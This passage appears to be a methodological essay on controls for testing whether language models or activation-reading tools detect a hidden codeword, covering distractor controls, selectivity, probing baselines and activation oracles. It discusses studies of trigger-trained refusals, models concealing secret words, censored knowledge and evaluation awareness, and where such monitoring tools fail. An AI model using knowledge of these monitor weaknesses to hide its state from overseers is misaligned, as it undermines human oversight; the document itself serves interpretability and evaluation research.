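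In one control, the additional training used synthetic stories instead of real books, and GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. But the book might still have been in the original training data. Cooper argues that to measure the effect of the summaries, the researchers needed to run the whole procedure, summaries included, on books published after the models' training. Without that control, nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% came from the prompts. The criticism doesn't apply to the study's longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words and are far too long to have been pieced together from a summary.

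Even a prompt that contains only part of the original text can make the rest easy to guess. The competition problems in *How Much Is Left Matters* often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all the model has to complete when it is given 80% of the problem. The results also depended on the scoring rule, since with 60% of the problem supplied, exact matching flagged no problems and a looser rule that accepted close matches flagged 2.1%.

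### Three ways to empty the context

In the codeword test, the evaluator can leave the document space blank, fill it with unrelated minutes of the same length, or delete only the codeword sentence from the original minutes.

Leaving the context blank is the simplest way to test the probe question, but it also shortens the prompt and may lead the model to decline to answer. Prompt length can matter a great deal. Lederman and Mahowald found that injections at early layers produced far more reports when they asked about Qwen itself than when they asked about another model, and they at first thought this showed that Qwen had direct access to its own state. But the question about the other model was much longer. When they asked about Qwen in a similarly long prompt, the reports dropped too, and they lost confidence in their interpretation.

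Replacing the minutes with unrelated ones keeps the length similar but changes the subject, and Niu and colleagues found that even irrelevant sentences change a model's answers. Deleting only the codeword sentence keeps both length and subject nearly the same, but the remaining minutes may still hint at the codeword. If the detector then reports "marigold", the evaluator can't tell whether the question or the minutes prompted it. A blank run, which includes the question but no minutes, helps the evaluator tell which it was.

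The table shows which faults each version would catch, assuming the original minutes discuss flower beds and the unrelated minutes don't mention flowers. The probe question contains "marigold" only in the first row.

| Faulty detector | Blank | Unrelated minutes | Codeword sentence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies "marigold" from the probe question | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Reports "marigold" whenever there are documents | Passes | Caught | Caught |
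| Reports "marigold" whenever the minutes discuss flowers | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| Repeats every word in the documents | Passes | Passes | Passes |

### Why a detector that repeats everything passes

A detector that repeats every word in the documents reports "marigold" in 20 of 20 runs when the minutes contain the codeword sentence, and in 0 of 20 when there are no documents, because it has nothing to repeat. A detector that had correctly identified the codeword would produce the same results, so more empty-context runs can't distinguish the two detectors. A detector that repeats each word with probability r also passes, with a hit rate of r and a false-alarm rate of zero. Deleting only the codeword sentence doesn't help, because that also removes "marigold" from the documents.

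The repeating detector correctly reports context exposure, but it would report "treasurer" just as readily as "marigold". An evaluator who searches the output only for "marigold" would never notice this.

An empty-context control can also miss other faults that appear only when there is something to detect. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it had detected an injected thought. Without an injection, the logit for "NO" was 3.96 higher than the logit for "YES", which makes "NO" about 50 times as probable, so the model would produce very few false alarms. After correcting for this preference, they measured a detection accuracy of 97.3% for the strongest injections at the first layer. But those injections also made the model more likely to answer "YES" to unrelated questions. The injections shifted the logit difference towards "YES"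 by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

A control can reveal copying if it contains other text to copy. Cooper and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately bad test of memorisation, in which they gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct passages and told it to repeat them word for word. It repeated 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data. A control with no passage after the instruction would have given the model nothing to repeat, so the test would have looked sound. Cooper and colleagues instead used 3,000 passages from after the training cutoff as the control, and the model repeated 70.6% of them.

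## Distractor controls and the selective-echo check

To catch a detector that repeats its prompt, the evaluator has to give it a wrong answer to repeat. In the codeword test, this distractor is the word "lavender", and the evaluator counts reports of "lavender" as carefully as reports of "marigold". The probe question, "What is the codeword, if there is one?", contains neither word.

### Four designs

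| Design | What the minutes contain | A sound detector reports | A detector that repeats everything reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor alone | "The codeword is lavender." | lavender | lavender |
| Target and distractor together | "The codeword is marigold." Lavender comes up in passing. | marigold | both |
| Roles swapped across runs | As above in half the runs; in the rest, lavender is the codeword and marigold comes up in passing. | the codeword of that run | both |
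| Target in an irrelevant role | Marigold comes up in passing, and there is no codeword. | nothing | marigold |

Using the distractor alone shows whether the detector responds to the target or to any word in that place. This matters most for detectors that give a yes-or-no result. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, studied models trained to give a fixed refusal whenever the rare string "tq" appears in a request. They also tried six other two-letter strings, one at a time. Qwen2.5 models trained with "tq" at the end of the request refused 99.5% of requests that ended in "tq", 99.0% of requests that ended in one of the other strings, and 0.3% of requests with no added string. Without the test of other strings, a refusal would have looked like a nearly perfect sign of "tq".

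This design can't expose a detector that repeats its prompt, because a copy of minutes about lavender doesn't contain "marigold". Exposing one requires minutes that contain both words.

Even then, a detector that always answers "marigold" will look perfect, since it never mentions lavender. Swapping the roles reveals the flaw, because the detector is wrong in every run where lavender is the codeword. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) applied a swap to the detector's evidence. Its judge models worked from lists of 50 tokens decoded from the activations of the model Kimi K2, and they scored between 74% and 100% with the right lists. When the researchers substituted a list from another example of the same task, the scores fell to about 4% or less, so the judges had not been guessing from the task alone.

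The most closely matched distractor is the target word itself in an irrelevant role. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, used this design to find which neurons in a code-writing model respond to elements of Python, such as the "for" that begins a loop. One set of prompts used the element in its proper role. Another had the same token in a comment, in a text string or as part of a name, with a similar mix of code around it. Subtracting the average activation in the second set from that in the first removes what the token contributes regardless of its role. In the codeword test, a similar distractor could have the treasurer report planting marigolds by the gate. The probe question then has to allow the answer that there was no codeword, or the model may say "marigold" only because it has no better answer.

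### Selectivity and precision

The selective-echo check, a descriptive name rather than an established term, asks whether the detector reports the target more often than matched distractors in the same context. The result is a difference between two rates:

selectivity = (report rate for the target) − (average report rate for the distractors)

A detector that repeats everything scores 1 − 1 = 0. One that repeats each word 60% of the time scores 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so copying less often doesn't change the score. A detector that reports "marigold" in 16 of 20 runs and "lavender" in 2 of 20 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the two words swap roles in half the runs, a detector that always says "marigold" scores 1 in one half and −1 in the other, which averages to 0.

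Both rates need to be published along with the difference, because a model can score near zero by refusing almost every request or by refusing few. Sumit and colleagues computed a similar difference from separate requests that each contained one string. The models that refused after almost any string had a selectivity of about 0.005. Smaller models trained on the outputs of other Qwen models, whose "tq" had appeared at random places, refused 16.1% of requests with "tq" and 18.6% of those with other strings, a difference also near zero.

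If a probe question names "marigold" but not the other word, a detector that copies from the question would have a selectivity of 1, so the question should name both words or neither.

The same fault also shows up as low precision. Recall is the share of the right items that a detector reports, and precision is the share of its reported items that are right. Suppose the minutes consist of 500 different words, one of which is the codeword, "marigold". A detector that repeats all 500 has a recall of 1/1, or 100%, and a precision of 1/500, or 0.2%. An evaluator who searches the output only for "marigold" measures only recall.

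In *The Copy Ceiling*, O'Hare (2026) ran into this problem with a system that adds extracts from a knowledge base to a model's prompt. Across ten models, the extracts raised recall of the names in the expected answers from 26.5% to about 92%. A word-for-word copy of the extracts scored 96.4%, higher than any of the models, even though it would be useless as an answer because it isn't precise.

The models may still have done more than copy. O'Hare had GPT-4.1 check 240 credited names, and in 233 cases the answer also stated the relation the question asked about. The recall score didn't distinguish these answers from copies. The weakest credits were for names already in the question's subject, which an answer could earn by restating the question. GPT-4.1 accepted only four of the seven such credits in the sample.

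### Control tasks in probing

The word "selectivity" comes from research on probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A probe with high accuracy may have found the property in the activations, or it may have learned the answers from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell how much of the accuracy could come from the probe itself.

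Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 used for parts of speech. "Dog" might get the label for verbs, and it keeps that label wherever it occurs. Nothing about language predicts these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a simple linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the flexible probe's score on the random labels shows that it could have memorised most of its answers. The control also reversed the ranking of ELMo's layers, because linear probes were slightly more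 accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4).

The selective-echo check is based on an idea from Hewitt and Liang, who compared two sets of labels for the same words. The check instead compares two words in the same context.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the random labels in control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has one label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. The paper proposed controls that alter the activations instead of the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) then showed that the two kinds of control are equivalent if the alteration is random. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measured how compactly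 the labels can be encoded using the activations, which avoids tuning a probe for selectivity.

The result of a control task can also conflict with other evidence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method in the study, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper questioned the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studied how models count letters, argued that control tasks don't apply when every test word is new to the probe, because the probe can't have memorised labels for those words. However, it might still use another cue, such as word length.

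*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes control tasks as a way to check whether high accuracy reflects the probe's own capacity. Recent studies tend to tailor the random labels to a suspected shortcut. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swapped whole sequences of labels between inputs, and its control probes were only as accurate as position alone would make them. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning would work when transplanted. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which keeps position as informative as before but removes any other link between activations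 and labels. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls.

### Which claim needs which distractor

If the claim is only that "marigold" appeared somewhere in the minutes, a detector that repeats every word in them is working correctly. Its report of "lavender" is also correct, and counting it as an error would penalise a good detector. A useful distractor for this claim is a plausible word that was absent from the minutes, such as "primrose" when they discuss flower beds, because a detector that guesses from the subject will report it.

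An unrelated absent word, such as "carburettor", is too easy to reject. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested this by giving models lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and asking whether the exact word "sleep" was in the list. The models combine attention with a running summary of fixed size. The researchers deleted what attention had stored about the list, leaving only the summary. Qwen3.5-4B then answered yes for 98% of words that had been in the list, 10% of unrelated absent words and 87% of related absent words like "sleep". Its selectivity would be 0.88 with unrelated distractors and 0.11 with related ones. The intact model made no false reports of either kind, so the errors came from the deliberate damage, but a test using only unrelated words would have missed most of it.

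Claims about uptake, or about a special role such as being the codeword, need a distractor that also appears in the text shown to the model. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, discovered this while building a reasoning test with invented categories. In a typical item, all snicks are cumps, all blints are snicks and Hannah is a blint, and the question is whether Hannah is a snick. In an early version, whenever the correct answer was "false", the question was about a category that had not appeared earlier in the item. The rule "answer true if the word appears" therefore gave the right answer to all 800 questions without any reasoning.

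Kean and Boix-Adsera rebuilt the test so that every category in a question also appeared in the item. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 73.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Gemma-4-12B scored 98.9% on the new version, so the questions were answerable. The original 99.8% was not evidence of reasoning, but the drop doesn't prove that Qwen had relied on the shortcut, because the new false questions also contain tempting logical errors that make them harder.

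The more specific the claim, the more closely the distractor's role must resemble the target's. A mention of lavender in the flower beds is an adequate distractor for showing that the model identified the codeword. If the claim is that the model identified the current codeword, the minutes should also list lavender as last month's codeword.

### Matching the distractor

A distractor should match the target in everything that affects how readily a detector reports it, except the property being claimed. The words around an item can have a very large effect on whether it is reported.

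Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, gave small models written solutions to school maths problems that the models had already solved correctly. Liu inserted a wrong number after the last step, left the right answer just before it, and had the models complete the final answer. The table shows how often they gave the wrong number.

| Wording around the wrong number | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
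|---|---|---|
| "the answer is" and the number | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| "actually it should be" and the number | 77.0% | 84.6% |
| The number alone | 44.8% | 26.0% |
| "Note:" and the number | 20.6% | 33.9% |

The target and the distractor need comparable sentences. If an evaluator put the target in an answer sentence and the distractor on its own, the framing alone would produce an apparent selectivity of 0.893 − 0.448 = 0.445 at Qwen's rates. If the target appears in "The codeword is marigold", the distractor could appear in "The name of the new boat is lavender", where the word is just as prominent but has a different role.

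Copying also depends on the model and on the information it already has about the number. When the wrong number was an intermediate result from the same solution, Qwen still copied it 86% of the time, but Llama only 25%. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen copied a wrong number in 9.5% of cases and Llama in between 4.5% and 31.7%. Liu did not repeat the comparison of wordings at that size, so the table gives little evidence of how strongly framing affects larger models.

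Position also matters. Liu moved the step containing the right answer through the solution and shuffled the others. Accuracy rose by 7 points for Qwen and 10 for Llama as the step moved from the beginning to the three-quarter mark, and by another 31 and 20 points as it moved from there to the end. If the codeword always comes in the last set of minutes and lavender in the first, a detector that favours recent words will look selective. Alternating their order prevents this.

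"Marigold" and "lavender" should be about equally common in ordinary text, and they should occur equally often in the minutes. *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether repeating a keyword in an agent's written procedures drew the agent towards a wrong action. In one condition the researchers replaced the keyword, and in another they replaced an unrelated word that occurred just as often. They found a suitable unrelated word for only 128 of 165 decisions, and they warn that averages over the two sets are not fully comparable. An evaluator who can't match every target should compare the conditions on the targets that have a match.

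Controls need to match the test material in length, for both single words and whole passages. To output a word that it splits into three tokens, a model has to predict all three in sequence, while a one-token word takes only one prediction. Sumit and colleagues used control strings with as many characters as "tq", but not all had the same number of tokens. For passages, *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends a control filled with random text of equal length. Without this control, a change in activations after adding examples to a prompt might come from the examples or from the longer prompt.

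Random text is a weak distractor for testing whether a model can pick out the right passage. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the necessary passage in the context and added others. Passages retrieved by a search lowered the score more than the same number of random ones, and the gap widened as more were added.

### Secret words in stories

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) used both kinds of negative control in one experiment. They gave a writer model a secret word, such as "violin", told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a story of five to eight paragraphs. A judge, by default the same model, then saw two stories and a word and had to pick the story whose writer had been given that word, so a judge that guessed would be right half the time.

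The other story came from a writer with either no secret or a different secret, depending on the version of the test. There were 15 secret words, including "lighthouse", "patience" and "copper". Judges often favoured whichever story came first (DeepSeek V3.2 chose it 76% of the time), so Holtzman and West showed every pair in both orders. In the version with two secrets, they also asked about each word, which makes 105 pairs × 2 orders × 2 words = 420 trials per model.

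No story contained its secret word, so a search for the word would have found nothing. The judges still did much better than chance for five of the seven models:

| Model | Other story: no secret | Other story: different secret | Different secret, told to avoid related themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.2% | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71.1% | 79.3% | 26.7% |
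| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4 | 59.7% | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.8% | 41.9% | 8.8% |

The comparison with no secret corresponds to an empty-context control. It shows whether the judge can tell a story written with the word from one written without it. But a judge might succeed just by noticing that a writer was hiding something. The writers without a secret were told only that they were creative writers, so the control removed both the word and the instruction to keep it secret.

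The comparison with a different secret corresponds to a distractor control. Both writers had the same instruction to hide a word, but their words differed, so the judge could not rely on signs of secrecy and had to connect the story with the particular word. Because the judge must choose one story, a judge with a score of p picks the right story at rate p and the distractor's at rate 1 − p. The selectivity is the difference between these rates, 2p − 1, which is 0.56 for Opus and −0.16 for GPT-5.4.

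A negative value can also be evidence of exposure. When Holtzman and West told the writers to avoid every theme related to the secret, six of the seven scores fell far below 50%. Opus, whose secret was "patience", wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds down a highway. The stories were so far from their secrets that the judges consistently chose the wrong option. Reversing GPT-5.4's choices would give 91.2% correct, but an evaluator would have to know about the instruction to see a reason to reverse them. Telling the judges to look for conspicuous avoidance brought only Opus (59.5%) and Grok (69.8%) above chance.

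Accuracy varied widely between words, which the averages don't show. With the ordinary instruction, GPT-5.4 was right every time about "entropy" and 86% of the time about "justice", but 4% of the time about "copper" and never about "bracket". A test with a single target word could have supported almost any conclusion. The choice of words also affected Opus, Sonnet, Llama and DeepSeek, which scored between 60.0% and 69.5% on nouns drawn at random from a frequency list, lower than on the chosen words.

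Some themes also turned up regardless of the secret. When told to avoid related themes, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those for "violin" and "copper". The story whose secret was "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room. A detector that looked for lighthouses would have raised false alarms on most of the stories and missed the only real case.

In another condition, Holtzman and West added a distractor to the prompt, telling the writer to focus on a second word instead of the secret. For Llama, the judge's score fell to 51% on the secret and was 71% on the second word. When judges had to name a word without a list of candidates, they found the secret in 12 of 75 trials, the second word in 9, and never both. Holtzman and West read this as a sign that a story follows one concept at a time. The evidence is weak, because if the two kinds of success were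 independent, we would expect both in only about 1.4 of 75 trials.

The 420 trials behind the main results are also not independent, because each model wrote 15 stories per condition and every story was used in many pairs. The reported statistical significance is therefore overstated. The similar results on two other sets of words are better evidence that the effect is real.

### Replacing whole passages

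A distractor can also be an entire passage. O'Hare gave a model 57 questions, each with an extract retrieved from a knowledge base, and compared these extracts with four alternatives: the extract with its sentences shuffled, the extract with the main names masked, an extract belonging to a different question, and one assembled from random sections of the knowledge base. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 5.

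The right extract raised the grade by 0.81 points over no extract, but the extract for a different question raised it by 0.63 and the random sections by 0.60. The 0.81 gain alone therefore does not show that the model used the right extract's content. The right extract beat the one for a different question by only 0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.45, and shuffling the sentences or masking the names made almost no difference. The experiment did not establish that the specific content mattered, though the interval is wide enough to allow a useful effect.

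The replacements also contained some of the relevant names. On average, O'Hare found 86% of the names relevant to a question in the right extracts, 29% in the extracts for a different question and 17% in the random sections. A replacement that contains part of the target makes the right passage look less useful than it is, so an evaluator who swaps in unrelated minutes should first search them for "marigold".

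## Checking tools that read a model's activations

A tool that reads activations can find a codeword that the model never writes. But activations also contain information about the prompt, so the tool can repeat the prompt even when the model doesn't. Suppose an evaluator records activations from a run with the five sets of minutes, and the tool outputs "marigold". The model may have been representing marigold as the codeword, or the tool may have reconstructed the minutes and picked the word out of them.

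A reconstruction would show only context exposure, which an evaluator who can record activations can normally check by reading the prompt. Such an evaluator is usually looking for evidence of uptake.

### How activations become words

An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. The evaluator gives it a prompt with a question and a row of placeholder tokens, one for each recorded activation. In the design that *Activation Oracles* describes, the activation h at each placeholder changes after the oracle's second layer to

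h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the recorded activation and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The scaling makes the added part exactly as long as h, whichever layer v came from. The oracle then answers the question as it would answer any other prompt.

Text inversion is a likely result of the oracle's training. In about 600,000 of roughly a million training examples, the oracle receives the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. In the rest, it answers questions about the system prompt or yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. An oracle could do well on most of these examples by reconstructing the text and answering from that.

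A natural language autoencoder works without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of models for this. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short description, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains the reason for this design: nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description directly, but it is possible to check how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained:

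1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This measure doesn't favour descriptions of the model's thinking over descriptions of its text. Before the main training, the verbalizer learns to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text, and that alone typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. A word-for-word copy of the text might score very well, because the reconstructor starts as the early layers of the model under study and could compute much the same activation from the same words.

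The descriptions also contain false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they were about themes rather than details, or if they recurred across neighbouring tokens. In the codeword test, minutes about flower beds could therefore lead a verbalizer to mention marigolds that aren't there. An absent distractor such as "primrose" would help to reveal this kind of error.

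The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced, uses a fixed calculation instead of a second language model. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes in an activation affect the model's final-layer activations at the same and later tokens. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

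scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the activation, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, W is the matrix that turns the model's final activations into logits, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation tends to make the model write, immediately or later. The basic lens can show only words that are a single token, so it would miss "marigold" if the model splits it into two tokens.

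### Comparing the tool with a reader of the text

If an ordinary language model can answer the evaluator's questions from the text alone, a tool's correct answers are no evidence that it found anything else in the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compared a forerunner of Activation Oracles with a text-only baseline on questions about six kinds of fact, such as the currency of a country named in the text. The tool received activations from Llama 3.1 8B, and the baseline was a copy of the same model with no extra training. Both averaged 64% correct. With Ministral 8B, the tool scored 61% and the baseline 68%.

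Li and colleagues also tested whether text inversion could produce such results. They trained a separate model to reconstruct text from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method also averaged 64%. The questions therefore can't be used to distinguish text inversion from a deeper reading, although the result doesn't prove that the tool worked by reconstructing the text.

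A harder test is whether the tool can report something the model has learned but the prompt doesn't contain. Li and colleagues trained a model on biographies of invented people, then used prompts that named a person without giving the facts. When the facts fitted the name, as when a person with a Portuguese-sounding name comes from Brazil, the tool identified the country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, the score fell to 3%. With made-up countries, foods and sports, it was zero on all six questions. For the model trained on shuffled facts, the tool's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so it probably inferred them from the names.

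The tool gave false alarms when Li and colleagues reversed the arrangement. They trained it on the invented people and gave it activations from a model that had not been trained on those people. A tool that reported only information from the activations would have scored zero, but this one scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing accounts for some of this. The rest probably came from what the tool had learned in its own training.

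Activation Oracles did somewhat better on a similar test. The prompt was only "My name is" followed by a name, which didn't imply the facts being tested. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% before oracle training to about 14% after it. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These rates are low, but they suggest that oracles can recover some information that a reader couldn't get from the prompt.

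These tools can also easily confuse the topic of a conversation with the model's state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an autoencoder to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. They flagged a transcript if the autoencoder's description at any of 50 randomly chosen tokens indicated such a belief. They used 50 ordinary coding transcripts as a negative control and flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

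A distractor control can strengthen this kind of evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. In one case, "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the prompt gave any plausible hint of it. However, the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model, so it might have shared the model's tendency to infer Russian.

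### Running the oracle without activations

An evaluator can check whether an oracle is answering from its own knowledge by asking the same question without supplying the activations. This no-activation baseline is the counterpart of the empty-context control. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) used it in a case study of subjects that Chinese models avoid, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Qwen3 models know about these subjects but often give false answers or refuse to discuss them. When asked what the model was hiding, the oracle revealed some of the censored information.

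The oracle revealed the information more readily when it was given no activations. It was a version of Qwen3, and its additional training had apparently weakened the censorship. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript also did about as well as the oracle on most of the prompts. The study used only three sensitive prompts, but given the baseline without activations, the oracle's answers are very weak evidence about what the other model was representing.

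A text-only baseline must be given the right amount of text. Jakkli and colleagues generated 2,000 pieces of reasoning from Qwen3-32B, looked for places where the model changed course, often with the word "Wait", and asked an oracle why it did so. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After they excluded cases that a model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained, or roughly 100 of 2,300 turning points.

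In a comparison on 181 cases, a baseline given only the probed tokens (the ones whose activations the oracle received) answered none correctly. When it was also given the user's problem, it answered 51 correctly. The activations at a token such as "Wait" depend on all the text before it, so a baseline given only that token has much less information than the oracle. This weakens another result, in which the oracle chose the right explanation from four options 66% of the time and a baseline given only the probed tokens did so 47% of the time. That test also had only 15 questions, so the gap is about three answers.

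### The same tokens after different text

Another control keeps the probed tokens the same and changes what came before them. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete problem and one that lacked necessary information. In one pair, the complete problem gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the incomplete one gave only its floor area. They collected 54 neutral phrases from the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether information was missing.

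In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same classification to the complete and incomplete versions of a problem. It reported missing information in 59% of the complete versions. Because only one classification differed, its hit rate on the incomplete versions must have been within 2 percentage points of this false-alarm rate. It never correctly identified what was missing.

The activations also depended on the earlier problem, so an oracle good enough at text inversion could have passed this test by recovering that problem, without reading anything beyond the text. On the other hand, the experiment didn't establish that the model was representing the missing information at those tokens, so the oracle may have had little to find.

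In a related experiment, Jakkli and colleagues edited the model's earlier reasoning so that the model would change course for a different reason. In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. The original reasoning used an algebraic identity and the edited version checked the last digit, but both led to the same probed tokens, ". Wait,". The oracle's explanation changed correctly from algebraic identities to digits, but "units digit" appeared immediately before those tokens. Across 15 edited examples, every correct change repeated a keyword from just before the probed text, so the information the oracle was getting from the activations was about nearby words.

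The oracle also defaulted to the same guesses, as Qwen did with "apple" in tests of injected thoughts. When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems before the model wrote them, it gave "10" and "12" for every problem, even when the answers were as different as 138 and −8,369. The right number may have ranked high among the answers it didn't give, but Jakkli and colleagues didn't test this.

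Some experiments with the Jacobian lens also hold the probed text fixed. The paper describes the words the lens finds as "neither pure echoes of the input nor predictions of the next token". In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones. The prompt contained neither number, so simple copying can't explain these readings.

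To test this more widely, the researchers compared prompts that told the model to think about a concept with prompts that didn't. Without the instruction, the concept almost never appeared in the lens. But removing the instruction also removed the words in it, and in another condition, merely mentioning a concept could make it appear almost as readily as telling the model to focus on it. Finding "marigold" with the lens would therefore be weak evidence that the model had adopted it as the codeword, since a passing mention of marigolds in the minutes might have the same effect.

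The researchers also put different questions before the same passage. When they asked what part of speech would come next, words such as "adjective" appeared in the lens at three tokens of the passage. When they asked for the next word itself, these words didn't appear, although the model correctly supplied an adjective. The lens output therefore depended on the question as well as the passage. However, the wording of the question about parts of speech was also in the context and may have made "adjective" more likely.

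### The same text in different models

To rule out text inversion, researchers have to keep the entire text the same while changing the right answer. They can do this by altering the model, for example by injecting a concept into its activations (steering).

Jakkli and colleagues steered a model towards the concept of pirates at strengths from 0 to 1 and asked an oracle, which reads the model's activations, questions such as "Is the model behaving strangely?" At a strength of 0.15, the model's output was nearly identical to its normal output. A language model that read only the output found no change, but the oracle detected the shift. At 0.5 the text was visibly different, and at 1.0 it was a string of fours. This is good evidence that the oracle can read something beyond the text, but it comes from a single concept. Testing several concepts on the same text would show whether the oracle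 can also tell them apart.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran such a comparison in September with models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. They made three copies of each of four base models, one for each of the secrets "moon", "ship" and "snow". The copies received the same prompts, which contained none of these words. An autoencoder trained on the original base model described the activations at every token. The table shows how often its descriptions named a secret word at tokens where the text was identical.

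| Base model | The copy's own word | Either of the other two words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

Text inversion can't explain this difference, because there was only one text to reconstruct. The verbalizer's own knowledge can't explain it either, because the same verbalizer read all three copies. A bias toward the word "moon" would have affected the descriptions of the ship and snow models too. The difference must come from something in the activations that the models didn't share, so using identical text with different right answers is the strongest selective-echo check for these tools.

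The descriptions were nonetheless wrong about the prompt. At the same token of the question "What is the secret word in this text?", the verbalizer described trivia about the moon for one Gemma-3-12B copy, a word puzzle about ships for another and vocabulary about snow for the third, none of which was in the prompt. An evaluator who discarded every description that misrepresented the prompt would also have discarded the secrets.

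The rates also depend on the evaluator knowing which words to look for. Roughly three quarters or more of the descriptions didn't name the secret, and those that did also mentioned other things. Someone who didn't know the secret would have to pick out the right word from all of these descriptions, which is harder than checking for "moon", "ship" and "snow".

### Confusion tables and favourite words

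In October, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested 20 secret words with each of the same four base models. They gave the autoencoder the difference between two activations:

Δ = (activation in the trained copy) − (activation in the original model)

Both activations came from the same token of the same prompt, so subtracting one from the other removes whatever the text contributes equally to the two models and leaves mainly the effect of training.

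They then counted how often the descriptions for each copy named each of the 20 secret words. The counts form a confusion table with a row for each copy and a column for each word. Correct reports are on the diagonal, where a copy's row meets the column for its own secret, and false alarms are in the other cells.

For most copies, the autoencoder named the right word much more often than the others. The clearest exception was "book". With Qwen2.5-7B, it appeared in the results for other secrets 40% of the time, so a high rate for the copy whose secret was "book" was only weak evidence that the autoencoder had detected the secret. "Song" had the same problem to a lesser degree.

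An invented table with two secrets shows how to detect a favourite word:

| Secret of the copy | Named "book" | Named "moon" |
|---|---|---|
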